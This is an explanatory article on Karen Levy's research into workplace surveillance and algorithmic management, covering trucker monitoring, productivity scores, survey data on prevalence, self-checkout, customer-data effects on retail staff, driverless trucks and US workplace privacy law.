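# Karen Levy on algorithmic management and AI monitoring of workers

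## Who Karen Levy is and what she says is new about monitoring at work

Karen Levy is a sociologist and lawyer who studies how organizations use digital technology to enforce rules and make decisions about people. She is an associate professor of information science at Cornell University, where she is also affiliated with the law school. She has a doctorate in sociology from Princeton and a law degree from Indiana University. Levy says much of her research is about work and workers; she also studies data collection in intimate relationships. Her main work is *Data Driven: Truckers, Technology, and the New Workplace Surveillance*, which Princeton University Press published in 2022.

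Levy has taken the same questions into other occupations, usually with co-authors. *Refractive Surveillance* (2018), written with Solon Barocas, examines how shops gain new control over their staff by collecting data about customers. With Pegah Moradi and Cristobal Cheyre, she has written about the extra emotional work that self-checkout machines create for cashiers. *Workplace Surveillance* (Breznitz, Levy and colleagues, 2024), a research plan, selects two more industries for comparison: hotels in Chicago, where pay is low and many workers are immigrant women, and advanced mining in Canada, where workers are scarce and very well paid. She has also written for general readers in *The Atlantic*, *Harvard Business Review* and the *Los Angeles Times*, among others, according to IAPP's profile *Karen Levy*.

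### The basic terms

Workplace surveillance is the collection of data about workers by or for an employer, in order to judge, direct or predict what they do. California Labor Lab's *The Impacts of Electronic Monitoring on Worker Mental Health* gives the examples of office software that can log an executive's keystrokes and take screenshots of the websites on the screen, and warehouse barcode scanners that show how long each worker spends on a task. A productivity score is a number or ranking that software computes from a worker's recorded activity, such as those barcode scans.

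Algorithmic management is the use of software to do managers' tasks, such as scheduling, assigning, rating, disciplining or dismissing workers. For example, a shop's software might use customer data to decide how many cashiers to call in and when. Algorithmic management can involve very little surveillance of staff, and an employer can record everything staff do without letting software make any decisions. In practice, employers tend to adopt the two together, and people often call the products for both "bossware". According to research reviewed in *It's Always a Losing Game* (2024), algorithmic management began in gig work, where an app assigns rides or deliveries, and has since become common in ordinary employment.

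### Why truckers

Levy began studying truckers in 2011. She had heard on the radio that the US Department of Transportation wanted to require electronic monitoring of drivers and went to a truck stop that same afternoon, as she recalled in New America's *In it for the Long Haul* (2022). Over the next decade or so, she talked to hundreds of truckers. Her study centers on the electronic logging device, or ELD, which connects to a truck's engine and records driving time and location. Federal rules have required ELDs in most long-haul trucks since 2017 to stop drivers from exceeding their legal hours, but Levy disputes that the devices have made the roads safer.

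Trucking companies then went beyond what the regulation required. They had to buy the devices anyway, so it cost them little to also track hard braking, fuel use and lane changes without a signal. They began to give drivers scorecards that compared them with their coworkers. Some added cameras that watch the driver's face for signs of fatigue. In her summary of *Data Driven*, Levy calls the government's system a "scaffold" for the companies' surveillance.

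She chose truckers partly by accident and knew none personally, but their reasons for taking the job suited her question. Nearly all the drivers she asked said, in one way or another, that they didn't want anyone looking over their shoulder. Many had first tried working in an office, a warehouse or a factory. In the May 2024 PBS interview *Surveillance, Truckers, and You*, she said that such autonomy is now harder than ever to find in jobs that pay low wages or require no college degree.

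In the same interview she called truckers "nothing special" as an example of closer digital monitoring, and said it is also happening in office work, medicine, law, finance, warehouse work and agriculture. She added that truckers are both like and unlike other workers. As in trucking, one device could lead to others in any workplace where the employer has already paid for the equipment. But other workers may resent monitoring less than truckers do, since Levy picked an occupation that attracts people who dislike supervision.

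### What is old and what is new

Levy points out, nearly every time she speaks on the subject, that managers have always watched workers. In the PBS interview, she gave the example of managers with stopwatches during the industrial revolution. Managers' aims of efficiency, productivity and profit have hardly changed either. She sees the same continuity in who is harmed, because new workplace technologies have tended to hurt workers at the lower end of the scale most and to deepen wage inequality.

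Levy knows most about the spread of monitoring to workplaces that were once hard to monitor. Unlike factory workers, who were all under one roof, truckers were on the move and far apart, so nobody could watch them all day until phones and mobile computing came along. Monitoring then spread to people's homes during the pandemic. In March 2022 Levy told New America that remote work had given employers a view into workers' homes during the workday, and that managers who no longer worked in the same building as their staff had come to rely more on tools such as keystroke logging and attention detection.

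The data employers collect have changed too, and now include biometric data. Eye trackers show what a worker is paying attention to, and vendors sell trucking companies wearable devices that measure a driver's heartbeat or brain waves. Employers also monitor more of what workers say to each other, because so much of it now passes through digital platforms.

Levy particularly emphasizes prediction. A manager with a stopwatch could only measure how fast someone had worked. Employers now use data to forecast which driver will crash, which employee will make a sale, who is about to ask for a raise and who is looking for another job. In 2024 she called such analysis "really fundamentally different". She added that these forecasts often carry over biases from the data behind them, a point she credited to Joy Buolamwini and Virginia Eubanks, two other writers on algorithms. Forecasts are also much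 harder for workers to dispute than claims about what they have already done.

The last item on her list is data about life outside the job. Her examples are workers' social media activity and how often they update their LinkedIn résumés, which can be a sign that they plan to leave. This is probably the weakest of her claims to novelty. The project plan she co-wrote with Breznitz and colleagues cites a history of the Ford Motor Company between 1908 and 1921 on how employers' monitoring has reached into workers' personal lives. Employers were already interested in workers' lives outside the job a century ago, though monitoring is now cheaper and easier to hide because they no longer have to send anyone to the house.

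That plan, from January 2024, is also more tentative about novelty in general than Levy's interviews are. It leaves open whether today's methods reach into new areas or continue old practice, and how much difference the quantity and speed of the data make. Its working hypothesis is that the pursuit of profit and the balance of power in the workplace are the main drivers of surveillance, not technology. It also expresses doubt that there is an "inexorable march" toward more control. Wearables are among the most intrusive forms of monitoring, yet mining companies adopted them mainly to watch over miners' health and to help rescuers find them. Workers have also sometimes blocked surveillance or forced employers to withdraw it.

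### How common monitoring is

Most of this would matter less if only a few employers did it, but for years nobody had good numbers. Around the end of November 2024, Levy complained on Bluesky of "surprisingly little good empirical data" on how common monitoring is, and said that people relied on media reports "or just vibes". She was welcoming *Your Boss is Probably Spying on You*, an LPE Project blog post about a new national survey by Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, who teaches public affairs at Columbia University. Hertel-Fernandez thanks Levy, among many others, for feedback on the research.

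The full results are in the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Estimating the prevalence of automated management and surveillance technologies at work* (2024). In July 2024 the polling company YouGov interviewed 1,273 US adults online who were employed or on temporary layoff. YouGov weighted the sample to match the population, and the margin of error was 3.3 percentage points. It asked workers how regularly, to the best of their knowledge, their organization did each of several things. The table gives the share who answered "all" or "some of the time".

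| What the question covered | Share of workers |
|---|---|
| Use of computers, phones or tablets, including messages, websites, applications and calls | 52.1% (of the 83% who regularly use such devices at work) |
| Video cameras on the work or the workplace | 44.6% |
| Electronic tracking of productivity, such as speed or quality of work | 36.8% |
| Electronic tracking of location, for example by GPS or ID badge | 26.6% |
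| Any of these four | 68.5% |
| Automatic assignment of schedules | 33.9% |
| Automatic assignment of tasks | 32.4% |
| Either kind of automatic assignment | 39.6% |

The often-repeated 68 percent figure is broad and could include a worker in a store with a security camera over the door. The 37 percent who report productivity tracking is a better guide to the kind of monitoring Levy mostly writes about. The figure for devices leaves out people who do not use them. As a share of all workers, it is about 43 percent, no higher than the figure for cameras.

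These are workers' perceptions, which may understate or overstate actual monitoring. US employers mostly have no duty to disclose monitoring, so some workers will not know about it, while others may believe they are monitored when they are not. A single survey also cannot show whether monitoring has grown. In one of the few comparisons over time that Hertel-Fernandez cites, based on surveys of union organizers, the share of union elections in which the employer used electronic surveillance rose from 14 percent in 1999–2003 to 32 percent in 2016–2021.

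In organizations with 1,000 or more workers, 88 percent of workers reported some monitoring, compared with 43 percent in those with fewer than ten. Monitoring was more common than average in transportation and warehousing, retail, health care and government. It was less common than average in construction, education and agriculture, although agriculture is on Levy's list. Black workers (82 percent) and Hispanic workers (73 percent) reported monitoring more often than white workers (65 percent), which Hertel-Fernandez attributes to the jobs they tend to hold.

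Pay and education made little difference to whether workers were monitored, which is in slight tension with Levy's view that new workplace technology is hardest on workers at the bottom. The finding does not refute her view, because workers who are equally likely to be monitored can still be harmed unequally. For example, a lawyer whose firm logs her web browsing and a packer whose employer times every item both count as monitored.

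Hertel-Fernandez also asked about health and safety. Of the workers who said their employer tracked their productivity all the time, 46 percent felt they had to work faster than was safe or healthy, compared with 15 percent of those who reported no such tracking. The gap in anxiety at work was smaller, at 53 against 41 percent. About 9 percent of the constantly tracked workers had been injured at work in the past year, compared with about 4 percent of the untracked, and a gap remained after adjustment for industry, occupation, employer size and personal characteristics (9.6 against 5.2 percent). Only 7 percent of the whole sample, around 90 people, reported any injury, so the injury figures rest on small groups. The survey also can't show whether tracking caused these differences, because employers may simply choose to track jobs that are already dangerous and hurried. The purpose of monitoring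 seemed to matter too, since monitoring that workers saw as a means of discipline was associated with worse health and well-being, but monitoring to protect them or help them improve was not.

Other figures point in the same direction but add little precision. Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity* cites a 2022 *New York Times* finding that eight of the ten largest private US employers tracked the productivity of individual workers, often in real time. The count covers only those ten companies, though people sometimes read it as 80 percent of large ones. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found employers making more use of monitoring in jobs from trucking to office work and healthcare, but it drew on 217 public comments, and people who send the government comments about monitoring are not a random sample.

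### AI tools in 2026

Hertel-Fernandez's prevalence figures do not cover biometrics, prediction or life outside work. The evidence for those parts of Levy's list still comes from reporting on particular workplaces and products, a good deal of which appeared in 2026.

ABC News' *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (2026), an Associated Press story from August, describes a clinic that counted the minutes its pharmacist spent on calls and appointments, and a college where an administrator read the papers that students had uploaded for their writing teacher. Neither employer needed advanced AI. Wilneida Negrón of Coworker, a nonprofit that helps workers organize, told the AP that AI changes what employers can do with the records, because they can now assemble "dossiers" on workers and use them to punish people or try to predict their behavior. Negrón also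 said that the more intrusive tools tend to be tested on the workers with the least power in the labor market, which is close to Levy's own view of who bears the burden.

In October 2026, a coalition of research and labor organizations published *Bossware Comes to California*, a report that covers biometric monitoring and names dozens of platforms. Lansing (2026) writes in *Are You Sure You're Not Being Surveilled At Work?* that such products can collect data including fingerprints, facial features, eye movement, gait and voice, and that some systems keep tracking workers after their hours end. A list of products shows which ones employers can buy, but not how many employers have bought them.

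In a prominent recent example, Burger King announced a chatbot called Patty that runs in employees' headsets, according to Knowable Magazine's *Your boss is watching you* (2026). Patty alerts staff when a soda fountain is running low and tracks whether cashiers say "please" and "thank you."

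## What productivity scores miss, and how monitoring and automation change a job

Levy objects to productivity scores even when the software makes no mistakes. Software counts what is easy to record, such as the emails a worker sends or the minutes she spends in a document. The most valuable work often isn't recorded this way. Workers grow frustrated when they see that their real contribution doesn't count, and some leave. Science Friday, a US radio program, introduced a segment with Levy by saying that employers' data "aren't always a fair measure of efficiency or success."

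Suppose a company gives its account managers one point for each email and one for every five minutes of activity in a document.

| One day's work (invented numbers) | Ben | Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | 60 | 20 |
| Minutes active in documents | 300 | 150 |
| Score | 60 + 60 = 120 | 20 + 30 = 50 |
| Work the software does not record | None | Two hours on the phone persuading the largest client not to cancel; one hour teaching a new colleague |

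Ana was worth far more to the company that day, but Ben's score is more than twice as high. Changing the weights wouldn't help, because Ana is behind on both emails and document time. The company could also record phone calls, but the software would measure how long they lasted, not whether the client stayed. If Ana resigns, the average score of this two-person team rises from 85 to 120, so a manager who looks only at the scores will think the team has improved.

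A manager who knows about the phone call can ignore the score. The harm depends on how much weight the company gives the score, and an invented example can't show how often real employers give it too much.

### Does monitoring reduce original thinking?

Levy also says that close supervision makes people think less originally. Older management research gives this some support. In two field studies published in 2003, Jing Zhou found that employees with creative coworkers were more creative when their supervisors monitored them less closely. This is a correlation, and supervisors may choose to monitor their most creative employees less.

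Ethan Bernstein's *The Transparency Paradox* (2012) gives stronger evidence of causation, though it concerns output more than ideas. In a field experiment at a Chinese mobile phone factory, Bernstein used curtains to hide some production lines from managers. Output on those lines rose by roughly 10 to 15 percent. Workers had already found faster methods but had been hiding them from managers. Behind the curtains, they could use these methods openly and try new ones together.

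Neither study involved software that watches people. Rachel Schlund and Emily Zitek, two researchers at Cornell, compared monitoring by algorithms with monitoring by humans in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy and increased resistance* (2024). They ran four experiments with 1,195 participants in total:

- In the first (107 people), participants recalled times when a person or an algorithm had monitored them.
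- In the second and third (157 and 117 people), participants came up with ideas while either a person or what they took to be an AI monitored them.
- In the fourth (814 people), participants imagined working in a call center that monitored them in one way or the other.

Participants in both idea-generating experiments performed worse under the supposed AI than under a human. In one of the experiments, more than 30 percent criticized the AI's monitoring, while about 7 percent criticized the human's. People also felt they had less autonomy under an algorithm in three of the four experiments. In the call center scenario, this difference shrank when the company said it would use the monitoring to help workers improve rather than to evaluate them.

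These results fit Levy's claim but don't establish it. Schlund and Zitek compared two kinds of monitoring, so their results can't show how people would have done without monitoring. They also judged performance by the number of ideas, which is a kind of productivity score, and a person with fewer ideas may still have had the most original one. The tasks were short, and over months employees might get used to an algorithm or come to resent it more.

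*Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites research by Yost and colleagues, who found that electronic surveillance provoked resistance, which was associated with stronger intentions to behave counterproductively at work. The paper suggests that employers explain the monitoring rules clearly, so that staff see the software as a replacement for human oversight rather than an addition to it.

### Work that really can be counted

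Professional athletes are an obvious counterexample to Levy's argument, because they play inventively even though their teams measure nearly everything they do. But a team and its players agree on what counts as winning, while many office workers have no equivalent of the final score. Coaches also watch the game rather than relying on statistics alone.

In *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, Cheon and Erickson (2025) studied Amazon's warehouses, where software calculates how many items each worker handles per hour. Cheon followed three online communities of Amazon workers between 2020 and 2022 and interviewed 16 people from 16 warehouses in 12 states. Workers in these communities said that new pickers, who fetch goods from storage, have to handle more than 200 items an hour, and that the target reaches 420 in peak season.

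There is a good case for measuring this kind of work. The number of items picked is close to what the company wants from a picker. Amazon also has to scan every item to know where it is, so it would have the data even if it didn't want to judge workers. One interviewee described a packer's work as something that can be quantified and that the computer has to track anyway.

But even a warehouse has plenty of work that scanners miss. Workers call it "indirect", and it includes restocking stations, clearing away empty containers and training new staff. One interviewee who trained others said the computer showed her as doing nothing, so she had to enter a code by hand to explain the gap. Ana has the same problem in the invented example, but without a code like Amazon's to explain it.

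The rate can also misrepresent the work it does cover. A picker's rate depends partly on the items, rising with chocolate bars and falling with popcorn machines. One worker complained that her figures dropped whenever a conveyor broke down. If the system detects no activity for more than three to five minutes, it records "time off task", which the worker has to explain to a manager. One interviewee said that more than two hours of it meant instant dismissal.

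Managers can correct the record, which makes the system less rigid than it sounds but also makes the numbers less objective. Interviewees said it helped to be on good terms with a manager, and one said that managers edited records to make their own figures look better. Another, whose managers constantly checked workers' speed, blamed the managers and not the technology. Some workers also found ways to raise their recorded rate without moving more goods. Cheon and Erickson compare this to the games that factory workers have long played with their quotas, which make dull work bearable but also keep everyone trying to meet the company's target.

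Cheon had no access to the warehouses and interviewed no managers, and people who discuss their rate online may be unusually worried about it. So the study is better evidence of how the system can go wrong than of how often it does. It still limits the case for scores considerably, because even in a job with a natural unit of output, a score doesn't mean much unless someone knows what happened on the floor.

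### Why automation can bring more surveillance

Levy came to think that automation and surveillance are complements, meaning that more of one leads to more of the other. She had asked herself whether self-driving trucks would make her research moot, she said in The Good Robot's *Worker Surveillance and the US Trucking Industry with Karen Levy*, a podcast interview recorded before her book came out in 2022.

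Her reasoning starts from the "handoff", the moment when an automated vehicle needs a person to take over. People are bad at paying attention for hours while nothing happens and then reacting immediately in an emergency. Levy said that a person who has stopped paying attention needs about 16 seconds to take over, far longer than a driver has before a crash. She credited these findings to other researchers.

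Companies that still want a human on standby therefore monitor drivers to keep them alert, so drivers are watched more closely than before even though they do less of the driving. A camera tracks the driver's face, and the system buzzes, flashes a light or shakes the seat if the driver's attention drifts. Levy had read about one company's idea of giving inattentive drivers a light electric shock.

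This argument applies only to machines that need a person to take over at short notice. If a truck can pull over safely by itself, nobody has to sit in the cab watching the road, and the employer no longer has this reason to film a driver's eyes.

### Self-checkout

In *Pseudo-Automation*, Moradi, Levy and Cheyre (2024) argue that supermarket self-checkout mostly passes the cashier's work to an unpaid, untrained customer rather than automating it. They asked how this affects the cashiers who remain.

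Moradi interviewed 22 current and former cashiers in 15 states who had all worked at both self-checkout and ordinary lanes in the same store. The researchers found the first ten through a workers' rights organization and an online forum for retail workers. Because those cashiers might be unusually critical of management, the researchers found the other 12 through a Facebook advertisement. They noticed no meaningful difference between the two groups.

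The cashiers described several changes:

- At self-checkout they had to deal with several customers at once, where an ordinary lane has one at a time.
- Nearly every conversation there began with a problem, such as a scanning error, an age check or a suspected theft.
- The ordinary lanes got harder, because customers with a few items went to the machines and those with full carts did not.

The second change matters most for Levy's wider argument, because it turns cashiers into monitors. When one grocery cashier told two customers that they hadn't paid for meat under their cart, the customers verbally abused the cashier. Stores usually told staff not to confront thieves, but still relied on them to spot theft. Cashiers handled this by blaming the machine, even when they suspected the customer, or by being so helpful that a would-be thief gave up. Moradi and colleagues point out that better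 machines could make this harder, because a cashier can't blame a computer that everyone believes is right.

Although self-checkout made the job worse in some ways, some cashiers preferred it, either because the work was more varied or because they could mostly stand there until something went wrong. Some stores also timed cashiers on the ordinary lanes, and self-checkout relieved some of that pressure. In this respect, automation reduced the monitoring of workers, even though it also gave them customers to monitor. This suggests that automation and surveillance don't always increase together.

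All but two of the interviewees were still working as cashiers, so people who had lost their jobs or quit in frustration are largely missing. This limitation, which the researchers acknowledge, matters for the finding that cashiers worried less about losing their jobs than about how the work had changed. The interviews also leave out people who were never hired because a machine was installed instead. One store manager, for example, had asked for a third employee and got a self-checkout machine.

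### Counting jobs and neglecting dignity

Levy thinks policymakers pay too much attention to how many jobs automation will destroy and too little to what happens to the jobs that remain. In a November 2023 talk reported in Boston University's *New Surveillance Technologies ‘Change the Dignity of Work’*, she agreed that counting jobs matters but said it was "equally important" to ask how it feels to do the work. Dignity is harder to track than employment, but she said changes to it arguably affect many more workers than displacement does.

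Levy's complaint about productivity scores also applies to employment figures. Governments count jobs because jobs are easy to count, much as the software counts emails. Almost all the truckers she interviewed told her that the technology treated them like children or criminals. Some quit over it, often the experienced drivers who Levy thinks the public should most want on the road. If a company replaced each of them with a beginner, employment figures would not change.

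Levy's claim about numbers is plausible, since more than a third of US workers report that their employer tracks their productivity electronically. But being tracked is not the same as losing dignity, and she offers no way to measure that loss. Workers who lose their jobs also usually lose more than those who get a camera in the truck cab. Policymakers would need some idea of how severe and how common each harm is to decide how to divide their attention.

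### Driverless trucks in 2026

On The Good Robot, Levy said that vehicles were "nowhere near" the stage where companies could deploy them without any human involvement. She also said that humans still had to be there and pay attention, which is now out of date. In July 2026 the developer Aurora (2026) announced its second fleet of trucks with nobody behind the wheel. It reported hundreds of thousands of driverless miles with no collisions that it attributed to its system, and expected to have 200 driverless trucks operating by the end of the year. Its earlier trucks had carried an observer at a partner's request, but the new ones don't need one, according to Aurora's *1Q26 Shareholder Letter* (2026).

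At the end of June, its competitor Kodiak had 35 trucks running with no one in the cab in the Permian Basin, an oil-producing region. In September, Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026) reported that the company was on track to start driverless long-haul service by the end of the year. Volvo plans to begin driverless operations with Aurora's system in early 2027.

In *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, Paxton (2026) notes the industry's long record of missed dates but now sees "signs of life", including an agreement by the carrier Hirschbach to buy 500 Aurora-powered vehicles. The Teamsters union sued to have California's rules on autonomous trucks repealed, but days later, in August, the state issued its first permits to test them, according to Popa (2026) in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*.

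Levy put the number of US long-haul drivers at almost two million, which makes the 200 trucks to date about one for every 10,000 drivers. The monitoring she described is therefore still the relevant kind for nearly all truckers.

Much of this monitoring is gone from driverless trucks, which have no driver's face to film and no driver's hours for an ELD to log. Aurora's *4Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2026) advertises endurance "far beyond hours-of-service limits", the limits that ELDs exist to enforce.

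But people are still involved, at a distance. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a March 2026 report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on letters from seven companies, found that all seven used remote workers to help vehicles in confusing situations. None would disclose how often these workers step in. In that sense, Levy's first statement, that humans would have to be involved in some way, still holds.

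Some of the monitoring has moved to these offices along with the work. In a February 2026 letter to Markey, Aurora (2026) described how it manages its remote assistants in Texas and Pennsylvania, some of whom used to operate its trucks. The assistants work 12-hour shifts. The company records each session from the moment an assistant opens the software and links it to that person's user ID. It says it reviews the recordings to improve its products and policies, but it also uses metrics to assess the assistants' efficiency and performance. A "sanitized" workspace policy limits personal devices and irrelevant conversation.

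Some of this is benign. Aurora's assistants can take time off for fatigue, and a policy protects them from retaliation for reporting it. Long-haul truckers might want the same terms, since they lose money whenever they stop driving. There are also good reasons to check remote assistants' work. Markey's office cites a federal investigation of a Waymo robotaxi that illegally passed a school bus after relying on wrong information from a remote assistant.

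The reason for the monitoring has changed, though. Aurora's assistants can't steer or brake, and if nobody answers a truck's request for help, the truck is supposed to pull off the road safely by itself. The job therefore no longer involves the split-second handoff at the center of Levy's argument. It looks more like work in a call center, where the employer records sessions and measures performance.

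It also involves far fewer people. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis, or about one for every 43 cars. Aurora didn't give a figure for its trucks. If trucking goes the same way, total worker surveillance may fall even if each remaining worker is closely watched. Automation would then complement surveillance in the short run and mostly replace it later.

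The attention problem could still come back. In NC State's *How a New System Could Help the Remote Drivers* (2026), the psychologist Jing Feng says that remote operators get bored when all goes well, and that they monitor two vehicles very well but do much worse with four. Feng and colleagues propose that operators follow their vehicles more closely and continuously, instead of waiting for a call for help, so that they can anticipate problems. The researchers have not yet tested the idea. If companies adopt it, they will again be paying people to watch for something that rarely happens, and will have the reason Levy gives for checking that those people are paying attention.

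## Employers' power over workers and the limits of privacy law

Levy sees monitoring mainly as a way for employers to gain power over workers. In Mechanical Dolphin's 2023 *Scripturient Interview*, she called technology "kind of a red herring" and said "the real thing" was capitalism, industrial organization or exploitation.

The claim assumes that the employer chooses what to record, holds the data and decides what happens as a result. Levy says the first two fairly directly, at least about trucking, where companies decided what else to track once they had electronic logging devices (ELDs). In 2023 she said that a dispatcher may overrule a driver based on data the driver can't see.

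She is more tentative about who decides what happens as a result. In their research plan, she, Breznitz and colleagues only ask who decides what the data mean, for example whether more emails in a day show higher or lower productivity. Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham University, is blunter. She wrote that "nothing except for unionization or new laws" would stop employers from using their data to adjust wages more precisely. Drake quotes the line in *The New York Review of Books*. The legal scholar Brishen Rogers takes a similar view in Boston Review's *Workplace Data Is a Tool of Class Warfare*.

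Employers don't always control all three. The government, not trucking companies, decided that ELDs must record driving hours. Breznitz and colleagues point out that customers can also supply the data.

### Watching one group to control another

Most arguments about surveillance involve two parties, a watcher and the person watched, and treat privacy as the watched person's ability to limit what the watcher can do. Levy and Barocas added a third party in *Refractive Surveillance*. The term covers any case where collecting data about one group increases control over another. For example, schools judge teachers by their students' results, and medical institutions are commonly assessed on their patients' health.

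Levy and Barocas use shops as their main example. They wrote about them for *Harvard Business Review* in August 2016, saying that debates about consumer privacy had largely missed this side of the subject, and they set out the full argument in the 2018 paper. Shops had long counted people at the door, but vendors were now selling sensors that detect the signals phones send when looking for Wi-Fi, which let a shop recognize the same phone on a later visit. Other products used cameras to guess a shopper's age, gender and mood. Physical shops wanted to know as much about their customers as online shops did, including which products they looked at and put back.

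Levy and Barocas drew on vendors' material, the trade press and industry white papers. They did not measure how many shops used these systems or study one in operation, and they called the result "an aspirational model of the near future of retail". Vendors have a strong incentive to exaggerate what their products can do, so the paper is good evidence of what they were offering managers but much weaker evidence of what happened to staff.

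"Refractive Surveillance" describes four ways customer data can affect workers. The data can change workers' schedules, how employers evaluate them, how valuable their knowledge is, and whether employers need them at all.

### How a customer count shortens a clerk's shift

Shops traditionally used past sales to decide how many staff they needed. But sales figures leave out people who saw a long line and left, so vendors recommend counting visitors as well. Scheduling software can then forecast demand in blocks as short as 15 minutes.

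Suppose a clothes shop pays a clerk named Rosa $15 an hour for a fixed Tuesday shift from 10 to 6. The shop installs a door sensor, and the software finds that Tuesdays are busy only around lunch and after 4:30, so it splits her shift in two. One Tuesday it starts to rain at 3, the software predicts fewer customers, and the manager cancels the second half.

| Rosa's Tuesday (invented numbers) | Paid hours | Pay | Hours she has to keep free |
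|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shift, 10 to 6 | 8 | $120 | 8 |
| Split shift, 11:30 to 2 and 4:30 to 6 | 4 | $60 | 6.5 |
| Split shift with the second half cancelled at 3 | 2.5 | $37.50 | 3.5, with no time to find other work |

The shop has saved $82.50 in wages compared with the fixed shift, and the sensor recorded nothing about Rosa. She now loses wages on quiet afternoons that the shop used to pay her for. Levy and Barocas describe this as shifting the risk of fluctuating traffic from the firm onto its workers.

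In three lawsuits in 2014, McDonald's workers claimed that managers made them wait unpaid until software showed there were enough customers for them to clock in. In a 2015 survey in Washington, D.C., about 30 percent of service workers said their employer used on-call shifts, which required them to stay available without any promise of work. Of those workers, 49 percent said they rarely worked during these shifts.

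Retail schedules were irregular long before phone sensors, as Levy and Barocas acknowledge, and a manager with only old receipts can still send a clerk home early. The evidence therefore doesn't show that tracking customers caused irregular schedules. Tracking makes forecasts more detailed and quicker to change, but the paper doesn't establish how many hours or dollars workers lose as a result.

The same software can also make schedules steadier. Starbucks changed some of its practices after a critical *New York Times* article in 2014, and the scheduling company Kronos added a tool that shows managers how stable and fair their workers' hours are. These cases support the argument about power, since the software's effect on Rosa depends on what her employer uses it to achieve.

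### Evaluation, client books and self-service

Customer tracking turned into staff evaluation partly by accident. A shop that wants to count its customers has to leave out the employees who walk past the same sensors all day. Vendors excluded them using staff badges that the sensors recognize, lists of employees' phones, or software that identifies staff on video. Once the system could distinguish clerks from customers, it could also show which clerk had talked to which customer, for how long, and whether the customer then bought anything. Vendors began to sell this as a separate service.

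A manager who used to judge a sales team by its total sales could now compare its members individually. Some vendors also offered to read customers' emotions from video, so a clerk could be rated well or badly on an encounter even if the customer bought nothing. In this case the employer is watching the worker as well as the customer, and Levy and Barocas accept that the two kinds of surveillance often operate together.

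Chico's, a women's clothing chain, is the clearest example of the effect on workers' knowledge. Its sales staff traditionally kept paper books with notes on their regular customers' tastes and purchases. A clerk with a good book had bargaining power because she could take those customers to a competitor. Chico's replaced the books with an app that makes the notes available across the company. It was also developing a feature to pass a departing clerk's "Love Lists" to a colleague. Customers get the same service from any clerk, and new staff can sell like experienced ones, but experienced clerks are easier to replace.

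Levy and Barocas saw Amazon Go, a convenience store that Amazon advertised in a 2016 video, as the end point of customer tracking. Cameras and sensors track what each customer takes, and the store charges her account when she leaves. The only employees in the video stock shelves or prepare food. The video promoted a single kind of shop, so it is weak evidence of how many retail jobs customer tracking would remove. Moradi and colleagues found that in stores with ordinary self-checkout, the remaining cashiers had to watch customers while being watched by managers.

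### Customers who act as managers

Customers can also monitor workers. In their 2018 paper "The Surveillant Consumer," Luke Stark and Levy describe consumers as managers when they supervise the workers who serve them, and as observers when they monitor people close to them, such as children.

*How technology turns consumers into spies* (Lefkowitz, 2018) gives some of their examples. Uber asks passengers to review their drivers. Domino's lets customers follow each step of a pizza's preparation and message the people making it. Levy said this saves companies some of the cost and trouble of monitoring workers themselves. A worker now answers to a manager "and also to you, who just bought a $9 pizza".

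Uber, TaskRabbit and Upwork feed the ratings into the algorithms that determine how visible workers are to customers, which workers qualify for incentives and which can keep working, according to Kellogg Insight, a business school magazine. The magazine describes the manager's role on these platforms as fully outsourced to customers.

That probably overstates customers' power. A passenger can give a driver two stars, but Uber decides how that rating affects the driver. In a case reported by Salon (2019), a restaurant customer praised a server on Yelp for his extensive knowledge of opera. The manager treated the praise as evidence of a problem and lectured the server, because conversations like that kept the table occupied too long.

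### Data collected for one purpose and used for another

The ELD is Levy's standard example of how monitoring grows. She said in 2023 that large trucking companies at first opposed the government's requirement to install it, but came to favor it when they saw what else they could do with the data. In her summary of *Data Driven*, she adds that insurers use the data in their analytics, as do firms that want to sell drivers things such as parking spaces.

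Levy told Mechanical Dolphin about a more personal case. A trucker with sleep apnea, a disorder that interrupts breathing during sleep, had called in to a radio show where she was a guest. His employer could see the data from his breathing machine, and if he slept less than seven hours, someone from the company phoned to ask what was wrong. The call might be kindly meant, and a tired driver endangers other people, but the arrangement still lets his employer monitor him while he sleeps.

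Because employers can reuse the data a monitoring system collects, it is hard to judge the system when it is introduced. A driver may have no objection to a device that proves he kept to his legal hours, and then find that it also ranks him against his coworkers. In their plan, Breznitz and colleagues raise the possibility of legal limits that would stop an employer from using data collected for safety to police productivity. They also ask whether anyone can separate the two purposes, since they often coexist.

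### Where privacy law stops

Privacy rules mostly protect the people whose data a company collects. The company may have to tell them about the collection, ask their permission or remove their names. Rosa's shop could put up a sign about the door sensor, track only the phones of customers who had agreed, and keep only anonymous totals. That would protect every customer's privacy, but Rosa would still be $82.50 worse off.

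Stricter privacy for customers wouldn't necessarily help her either. Levy and Barocas call the effect of consumer privacy on workers "equivocal". Her old shift might come back if shoppers refused to be counted, but they point out that customer data sometimes benefits workers, for example when it helps a clerk on commission make a sale or when the employer passes on some of its savings as higher wages.

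One could argue that Rosa's problem is scheduling rather than privacy, and that a rule requiring her employer to pay for cancelled hours would fix it without mentioning sensors. Levy and Barocas mention state and local bills to require pay for call-in shifts. They reply that privacy is more interdependent than the usual two-party picture allows, and that thinking about it this way connects it to economic inequality. That is useful advice for researchers, who might otherwise never ask how a customer counter affects staff, but it is less clear that privacy law should provide the remedy.

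Workers whose employers track them directly get little legal protection in the United States. In *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management*, Gelman, Hastings and colleagues (2026) review the law from a corporate security perspective. They think some monitoring is necessary, but they describe US workplace privacy law as a patchwork with large gaps. Federal law restricts wiretapping but allows a recording if one party consents. They count 28 states with some kind of workplace privacy law, on subjects such as personal social media accounts, biometric data, vehicle tracking and notice of digital monitoring.

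Illinois stops employers from demanding access to workers' personal accounts but lets them monitor how workers use company equipment. New York requires advance notice of electronic monitoring, and a new Maine law imposes a similar duty. Notice helps because workers can't object to monitoring they don't know about. But a worker who dislikes the monitoring usually has to accept it or look for another job, so her consent means much less than that of a shopper who can easily go to another store.

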